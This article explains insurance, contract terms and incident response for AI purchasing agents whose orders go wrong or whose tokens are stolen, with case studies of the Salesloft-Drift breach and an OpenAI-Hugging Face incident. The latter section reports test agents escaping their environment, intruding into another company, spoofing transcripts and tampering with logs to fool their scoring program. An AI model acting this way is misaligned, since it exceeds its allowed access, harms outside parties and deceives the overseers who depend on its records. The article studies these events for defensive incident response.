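Insurance can cover some of the remaining loss, but a firm's existing policies may not. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage, so such a policy probably wouldn't have paid for a mistaken order anyway. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI. It is for policies that cover professional mistakes and directors' decisions, and those policies matter more to a firm whose agent makes deals.

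Some insurers sell separate cover for AI. In 2025, the company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for legal claims against firms whose AI tools perform worse than expected. The policy may not pay if an agent got 6% of orders wrong in its first tests and still gets 6% wrong a year later, because its performance hasn't become worse. The buyer should also ask for written confirmation of whether its crime policy, which may cover a fraudster deceiving an employee, covers a fraudster deceiving an agent.

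Payment firms also offer protection. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* reports that American Express protects customers against eligible charges caused by an agent's error, and that Stripe covers certain purchases made through its Link wallet. By contrast, the retailer Best Buy's terms treat an agent's purchase as the customer's own.

The difference could matter often. In a study by the card network Visa of 22 models from 12 labs, shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs. In more than half of those failures, or at least one run in five, the agent made a purchase that didn't match the request. An agent that can buy only from approved suppliers may do better than these shopping agents, but the figures help explain why merchants want customers to accept the risk.

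### Terms that a small firm can't change

The main objection is that most firms can't negotiate. A buyer with 30 employees can discuss cancellation with a monitor supplier, but a large lab or payment firm will usually offer only standard terms. Those terms may limit the provider's liability to a few months' fees and let it change the model at any time. The supplier still expects definite promises from the small firm, even though the lab makes few to it.

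Some EU laws help a little. The Data Act makes certain unfair terms about data unenforceable when one business imposes them on another. The AI Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary standard contract terms for suppliers of high-risk systems. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can agree to give up its right to recover compensation from a small company whose software it uses, but it doesn't have to.

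A marketplace or trade association can get better terms because it negotiates for many firms at once. It can also impose one set of rules on buyers and suppliers, including a cancellation period and a single forum for disputes, so that two small firms don't each need a lawyer for an $18,000 order. But the small firms then depend on the marketplace, which writes its own standard terms.

Otherwise the buyer can limit how much it could lose from a bad term. If the router's liability is capped at $600, the buyer can route small orders through it and connect directly to the lab for larger ones. The buyer can also promise its own customers no more than its providers promise it. A supplier that insists on promising more can raise its price to cover the risk, and its buyer can then decide whether the router is worth keeping.

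## Stopping a failed chain and finding out what happened

A contract can settle who pays for a fraudulent order, but somebody still has to stop the next one. Suppose the supplier phones the buyer about three orders for forty monitors each. The orders came with valid tokens, but nobody at the buyer asked for the monitors. The buyer can't yet tell whether a product listing misled its agent or a thief copied its credentials, but it should start the same procedure in either case.

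### The procedure in order

1. The buyer stops the agent from starting anything new, along with its sub-agents and scheduled tasks. It does this in the software around the model, because a manipulated model may ignore an instruction to stop.
2. The buyer has the agent's credentials revoked at every firm that accepts them. Stopping the agent has no effect on a thief who holds a copy of its keys.
3. The buyer warns the other firms by phone. It tells them which credentials are suspect and since when, even if it doesn't know the cause.
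4. Every firm preserves its records. It suspends automatic deletion and copies the relevant logs. The buyer also saves the agent's memory and instructions, the tool definitions and the name of the model version.
5. The firms reconcile their logs to work out what the agent or the thief did.
6. They reverse what they can, starting with payments, because a thief may move the money on within hours.
7. They agree on the conditions for reconnecting.

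The early steps overlap in practice. One person can phone the supplier while another copies the logs, and neither should hold up the revocation.

In the fifth step, the supplier must decide what to do with each order that arrived under the suspect token. Li and Xia list four options after a revocation: honour, quarantine, reverse or challenge the action. The supplier might honour an order that the employee confirms, hold one that is still in the warehouse, and refund one that the buyer has paid for but not received. If the monitors have already gone to an unknown address, the supplier may challenge the buyer's claim that the order was unauthorised.

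The second step takes the most preparation, because no single firm can cancel everything.

| Credential | Who can cancel it | What may still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's certificate | The buyer's certificate authority | Requests to firms that haven't fetched the latest list of revoked certificates |
| Order token | The buyer's token system | Orders to a supplier that checks only the signature and expiry time |
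| Key to the router account | The router | Other keys to the same account |
| Access token for the catalogue | The catalogue firm | A refresh token, which its holder can trade for a new access token |
| Payment credential | The payment firm | Payments already on their way |

### Why a revoked token can keep working

Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without asking the firm that issued it whether it has been revoked. The signature is still valid after the buyer revokes the token, so the catalogue firm, for example, will keep accepting the token until it expires or somebody tells the firm to stop.

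Suppose a thief steals a token that is valid for another hour and uses it twice a second. That allows

2 × 3,600 = 7,200 calls.

If the buyer notices after ten minutes and revokes the token immediately, the thief has already made 1,200 calls. A service that never checks the token's status with the buyer will still accept the other 6,000. A service that checks before every call would block all 6,000, but every call would then depend on the buyer's status service. As a compromise, the service could reuse each answer for a minute, which would let through at most 120 calls after the revocation.

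This gets worse if the catalogue firm has passed the token to a search company or used it to open its own session, which can outlive the token. If three services each accept the stolen token separately at the same rate, a thief can make 21,600 calls in the hour. The number of calls is only a rough guide to the harm, since a single call can export a whole database.

### Security signals between firms

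Software can pass on a warning faster than people can. The buyer's identity provider is the system that logs in the buyer's staff and agents. If it detects that an unauthorized party has the agent's key, it can send a signed message to every firm that has subscribed to such alerts. The message identifies the agent, the kind of event and the time. The supplier's software checks the signature and ends the agent's open sessions.

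Both firms have to use the same identifier for the agent, or the supplier won't know which sessions to end. They also have to agree on who may send alerts, because a forged one could shut down a healthy chain. The supplier's software then has to act on the alert, perhaps by holding new orders until a person has phoned the buyer.

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes shared signals and a standard way to revoke tokens as two parts of IPSIE, a security profile that Okta is developing with other members of the OpenID Foundation. In a later post, Okta says it already exchanges threat information with partners such as CrowdStrike and Zscaler, and that a company can use Okta's products to end compromised sessions across applications in seconds. But Okta says the problem remains unsolved across separate organisations. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, writes that connected firms have no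 standard way to receive notice of a revocation. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells products in this field and gives no figures for how many firms exchange such signals. A buyer should therefore ask each firm in its chain whether it can receive these signals, and keep a phone number for those that can't.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, a thief used the access of Drift, a chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to copy data belonging to many of Salesloft's customers. Firms put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft stored the OAuth tokens for these connections. Anyone who broke into the part of Salesloft's systems that held the tokens could therefore reach customers' Salesforce accounts without breaking into Salesforce.

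The next table combines three accounts of the breach. Salesloft's *Trust Center* contains the company's notices and its summary of an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the account by Google's investigators. Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company that used Drift, published its own timeline.

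| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Start of the intrusion, according to Mandiant |
| 8 to 18 August | The thief uses stolen tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 17 August | The thief copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesloft and Salesforce notify Cloudflare |
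| 28 August | Google confirms that the thief also had tokens for Drift's email connection |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Okta reports this as 700 companies having been exposed, which is a stronger claim than Google's count supports.

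Salesloft said in its first notice that it detected a problem in Drift and cut the connections to Salesforce the same day. That was 151 days after the intrusion began and two days after the last reported theft from Salesforce. Cloudflare had noticed nothing wrong before the vendors contacted it, although the thief had first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August. The main export took just over three minutes, so even a token that expired after five minutes would have allowed it, though the thief would have needed a new token for each earlier visit.

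Kolhe blames the damage on a missing protocol for coordinated revocation. The dates only partly support this. Salesforce was able to end Drift's access to all its customers' accounts at once, but the thief had finished copying by then. The delay in detection therefore mattered most in this case.

Coordination was a bigger problem outside Salesforce. Salesloft at first told customers without a Salesforce connection that the breach didn't affect them. Eight days after the main revocation, Google found that the thief had used email tokens on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of accounts, and Google revoked those tokens. Some customers had also connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. Salesloft couldn't cancel those keys, so it had to ask each customer to revoke them at the service concerned. As a result, there is no single date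 on which the thief's access ended everywhere.

A customer that heard nothing also couldn't assume it was safe. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that the breach affected it, but investigated anyway and found one exposed email account. Workday learned of the problem on 23 August and immediately disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens, without waiting for more information.

The thief tried to hide the theft by deleting the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs. It then searched the copied support cases for passwords and keys that its customers had pasted into them, and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Cloudflare couldn't get the data back, but replacing the tokens stopped the stolen copies from working. It found no suspicious use of the tokens.

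Okta found in its logs that somebody had tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account too. The attempt failed because Okta allowed access only from approved internet addresses. This is good evidence for restricting addresses, but the restriction would not stop an intruder who sent requests from the vendor's own servers. Okta adds that many online services don't offer it.

Stopping the connections also caused problems. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, it disabled all connections to Salesloft products on 28 August as a precaution, including those unrelated to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce each kept running but no longer exchanged updates, so customers' records in the two systems stopped matching. Salesloft then helped each customer reconcile its data before switching the connection back on. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account and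 reconnected them one at a time, with new secrets and stricter controls.

Customers had to make that decision without a full explanation of the cause. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft hadn't said how the intruder got into its account at GitHub, a service for storing code. In a later summary, Salesloft said that the intruder used GitHub access tokens, but not where they came from. It also said that Mandiant had verified the repairs and the separation between Drift and Salesloft's other systems.

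Gainsight, a software company and one of the affected customers, was then breached itself. SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025) reports that the breach may have exposed more than 200 Salesforce customers' data that November. In Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025), the security executive Denis Calderone describes the two breaches as nested, with Salesloft's exposing Gainsight and Gainsight's exposing its customers. This time Salesforce detected the unusual activity and began to revoke access within about a day, according to the security firm Mitiga. But Mitiga mentions reports of unauthorised access from early November, so the breach may again have gone unnoticed for some time before the quick revocation.

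### How long the next firm waits

Each firm in a chain can pass on a warning only after receiving it. Cloudflare heard about the theft six days after it happened, and its customers heard ten days after that. Cloudflare spent part of those ten days working out whose data the thief had copied. It could have sent a general warning sooner, but that would have worried many customers whose data was safe.

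The delay was far longer in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June 2026, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The dates don't show when anyone first discovered the access. That matters because a four-hour notice deadline, like the one proposed for the monitor purchase, starts only when a firm suspects something and can't shorten the time before then.

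### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence was spread across both companies' systems, and both brought in outside help.

| Party | What it could examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts and messages, and its own network | Its own conduct was under investigation |
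| Hugging Face | Its own logs, from which it reconstructed about 17,600 actions | It had no direct access to the agents' instructions or to OpenAI's network |
| CrowdStrike | The agents' actions in both companies' networks, and the effects on others | It was working with OpenAI |
| Reviewers from METR and Redwood Research | Evidence of the agents' behaviour, over six days at OpenAI's offices | OpenAI chose the main period they studied |

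OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations almost by accident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI finished an internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI learned from this that its agents were behind the attack.

METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control, reviewed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they note in the text. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they worked without payment. These conditions make the review more independent than OpenAI's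 own report, although OpenAI still controlled the building and the records.

The records also needed checking. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the reviewers examined were spoofed. In a shorter post about the report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick the program that scored their test. An investigator with only the transcripts could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion. Hugging Face's logs provided a second account from outside OpenAI, though the agents had also been inside Hugging Face's systems.

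Published accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. The METR review concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents looked at, but the reviewers could also study what the agents wrote to one another, so the review's account is probably better supported.

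The accounts also cover different periods. Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, while the web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues gives 26 June to 13 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed before the attack. The outside review therefore can't settle how the behaviour began, and readers depend largely on OpenAI for that.

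OpenAI revised its account of who else was affected. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company disclosed limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later said that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular were separate. The article argues that such corrections are normal as long as each one is dated, so that readers can see what a firm knew at the time. The buyer and the supplier should likewise date each correction to their incident reports.

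METR wants future investigations to go further and find out which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower first investigation to establish the basic facts. A supplier with forty monitors on a lorry needs a similar first investigation, because it has to know within hours which orders are suspect, even if nobody can explain the agent's behaviour until the following month.

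### What firms could rehearse and agree beforehand

Nobody can rerun these incidents with better preparation, so the benefits described here are inferences from the dates and from Okta's experience.

A rule to warn every customer as soon as access was revoked would have given Cloudflare three more days to look for exposed keys, but it would not have protected the support cases, which the thief had copied on 17 August. With an up-to-date list of each customer's connections, the response might have covered the email tokens and API keys on 20 August instead of days later. Restricting the internet addresses from which tokens could be used would probably have prevented the most harm. Salesloft did not publish Drift's addresses until after the theft. If customers had entered them in Salesforce beforehand, many of the stolen tokens might have failed, as the one at Okta did.

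At Hugging Face, a shared contact for suspicious credentials might have linked the two investigations sooner. The outside review would be more useful if OpenAI and the reviewers had agreed on its scope before anything went wrong. They could have set it to start at the first known warning sign, so that the company under review would not choose the dates.

The buyer and its partners can test much of this in a morning. They create a token that works only for test orders, place three of them, and declare the token stolen at 10 a.m. The buyer then revokes it, phones each firm and keeps trying to use it. They record four things:

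- how long each firm takes to answer the phone
- when each firm's systems last accept the token
- whether each firm can produce its log of the three orders
- whether the supplier can cancel the orders and the payment firm can return the test payments

Suppose the supplier starts rejecting the token four minutes after it is revoked, but the catalogue firm keeps accepting it for 52 minutes because it never checks with the buyer. At two calls a second, a real thief could make 6,240 calls in that time. The catalogue firm could then either check each token's status or accept only tokens that expire within five minutes. The second option would limit a thief to 600 calls.

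The drill should include reconnecting, since firms are under pressure to reconnect quickly. The buyer issues new keys, confirms that the old ones fail at every firm, and compares its list of open orders with the supplier's. It then places one small order and has a person check it before the agent resumes normal work. The firms should also agree on who may approve the restart and how the employee can order monitors by phone in the meantime.

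A lab or a large payment firm is unlikely to join a drill for one small customer. The buyer can still revoke its own test key with that firm and measure how long the key keeps working afterward.
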